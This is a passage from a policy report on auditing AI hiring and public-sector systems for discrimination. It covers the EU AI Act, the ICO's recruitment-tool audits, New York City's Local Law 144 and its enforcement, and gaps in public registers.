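These checks do not require access to the model's inner workings. Access matters when an organisation wants to find the cause of a bias or correct it, and the AI Act gives only limited help with this. If a company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer who uses a general chatbot to score CVs when the provider's terms forbid it could therefore take on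 the provider's legal duties without getting the provider's help.

### Monitoring groups without knowing who belongs to them

To see how a system treats real applicants, an organisation has to compare their outcomes by group, but it often lacks the data to do so.

Some recruitment software guesses missing demographic data. In its audits of such tools, the ICO found that several providers inferred gender and ethnicity, often from a name alone and frequently without candidates' knowledge (*AI tools in recruitment*, 2024). The guesses worked only for broad categories such as "Asian" and could not cover characteristics such as disability.

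Wrong guesses also make discrimination look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large and their true pass rates are 30% and 20%. If the software assigns 75% of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to who passes, the measured rates are:

group A: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 20% = 27.5%

group B: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 30% = 22.5%

The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to five. The ratio of the rates rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

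The ICO suggests asking candidates directly in an optional survey after recruitment. This gives more accurate labels, but rejected candidates may be less willing to answer. Small numbers are also a problem, as in the Home Office's trial. A small employer may need several years of data, or a provider that combines results from many customers. However, the pymetrics data showed that an overall average can hide a problem at individual employers.

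### What British auditors found

The ICO audited developers and providers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. Many monitored accuracy and bias, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum, and could show that they had changed their tools in response. Others had done much less, and one had launched a tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random".

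Another provider had built a large database of potential candidates from public profiles. It had not tested its search tool for bias itself, and the outside organisation it used had tested the tool only with artificial data. The provider also guessed people's gender and ethnicity and let recruiters include or exclude candidates based on these guesses, so a recruiter could easily discriminate even if the tool ranked candidates fairly.

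The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest, and the ICO later checked the progress of companies with serious outstanding problems. This is some of the best available evidence that an audit can change what providers do, but the ICO did not measure whether candidates got fairer results. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also be more careful than others. The programme shows how well providers govern their tools, but it left out generative AI, so it does not show how language models treat applicants.

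### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have each automated tool they use for hiring or promotion independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to require such an audit. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 a day, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

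The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, or that scores above the median, and divides it by the highest share for any group. The law requires these impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two categories. A hypothetical example with four groups of equal size shows how a tool can pass the four-fifths rule for race and sex separately but fail it for one combination.

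| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 18% | 0.60 |
| Black women | 30% | 1.00 |

The lower ratio is 0.89 when people are compared only by race (24% against 27%) and also 0.89 when they are compared only by sex, so neither comparison shows how badly the tool treats Black men.

The audit does not cover age or disability, and the law does not ban a tool with a poor ratio. Publishing the results is supposed to create pressure, but that can only work if employers publish them.

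Few employers seem to publish audits of their hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a missing report is a violation.

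New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) cites poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company can account for several violations, so these figures do not give a compliance rate for the city.

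DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. So far, the experience is better evidence about weak enforcement than about audits themselves. So few employers publish their ratios that nobody can tell whether publication would push them towards fairer tools.

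### What equality bodies can demand

An equality body can use the AI Act's powers only if its national government has listed it. It can then request documents about high-risk systems, such as a provider's test results or an authority's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), if it needs them for its work.

The 2024 version of the act let these bodies request documents directly from companies and authorities. Since July 2026, they have had to go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. The regulator must obtain any missing documents without undue delay. EDRi expects this extra step to slow investigations, though equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

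If the documents do not show whether a system discriminates, the equality body can ask the regulator to organise a technical test. This power could be more useful than access to the documents. Shrishak and Pénicaud give the example of a benefits system that works well for Black people overall but poorly for Black women. The provider's file may not include separate results for Black women, but a new test could produce them. The regulator can order a company to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

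Much depends on the technical standards that European standards organisations have been writing. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) gives two reasons: the standards determine what the documents contain, and the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies. If the standards require accuracy figures by sex and by race but not by both together, an equality body could receive a complete file that doesn't reveal bias against people of a particular sex and race.

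### What public registers leave out

People who do not know that an authority used AI have little reason to complain about it. The AI Act therefore creates a public EU database of high-risk systems. Providers enter each system's purpose, status and instructions for use. Public authorities register their own use of the system and add summaries of their impact assessments. They must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the database.

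The entries will often be least informative where people most need them:

- Systems for policing, migration and asylum go into a section that the public cannot see, and authorities do not have to enter a summary of their FRIA.
- Private employers do not have to register the tools they use.
- Ordinary chatbots that answer questions from the public are usually not high-risk, so they do not appear.
- A provider who decides that a listed use is not high-risk must still register the system, but since July 2026 no longer has to publish the reasons or the countries where it is sold.

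If an EU country used a tool like the one that produces Britain's asylum summaries, a claimant could not look it up in the public register. Even a complete public entry contains only a summary of the expected risks. Journalists and equality bodies can use an entry to decide what to investigate, but they would need data on outcomes by group to find discrimination.

Another weakness of registers is that they can depend on agencies to report what they use. New York City's yearly list of algorithms does, and the city's risk assessments are voluntary, according to City & State (2026). Agencies do not always recognise that a system they use is AI. A separate audit by the Comptroller covered four state agencies from January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology. It found that the motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition from its own AI rules. BABL AI's *DiNapoli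 Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* adds that none of the four agencies regularly audited its systems for accuracy or bias.

### Complaints, updates and withdrawal

Complaints can reveal errors that tests miss, but only if the person complaining can show what the system did. The EDPS describes an employee who says that a personnel chatbot gives false information about their career. The institution searches its databases, finds no error and rejects the complaint. It accepts the complaint only after the employee sends the full conversation, including the prompts, and then adds an instruction to stop the chatbot from giving the false answer. A rejected applicant has no such transcript, so the organisation has to keep the input, output and model version for each decision to be able to investigate.

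A provider can replace the model after a test, so a yearly audit may describe a version no longer in use. Even the same model can behave differently on another server, as Gemma 3 did in the pain audit. An organisation can ask for a fixed version and rerun its own test cases before it accepts an update. It should also decide in advance how large a gap between groups would make it stop using the tool, and keep another way of doing the work. Without an alternative, staff may continue using a biased system because they still have applications to process.

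### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose the next contract. The auditor may also see only the data and settings that the company supplies. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems that affect fundamental rights will assess their own systems, without an outside auditor. Mittelstadt considers this weaker than an external assessment and therefore sees access for equality bodies as even more important.

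Regulators could choose the auditor and make the company pay. The European Union has partly adopted this approach for the systems that its AI Office supervises directly. The office can inspect companies, order access to their systems and appoint independent auditors. It can also charge companies that have broken the rules for the investigation. This removes the company's influence over who examines it. However, the powers date only from July 2026, and most hospitals, employers and councils will deal with national regulators instead.
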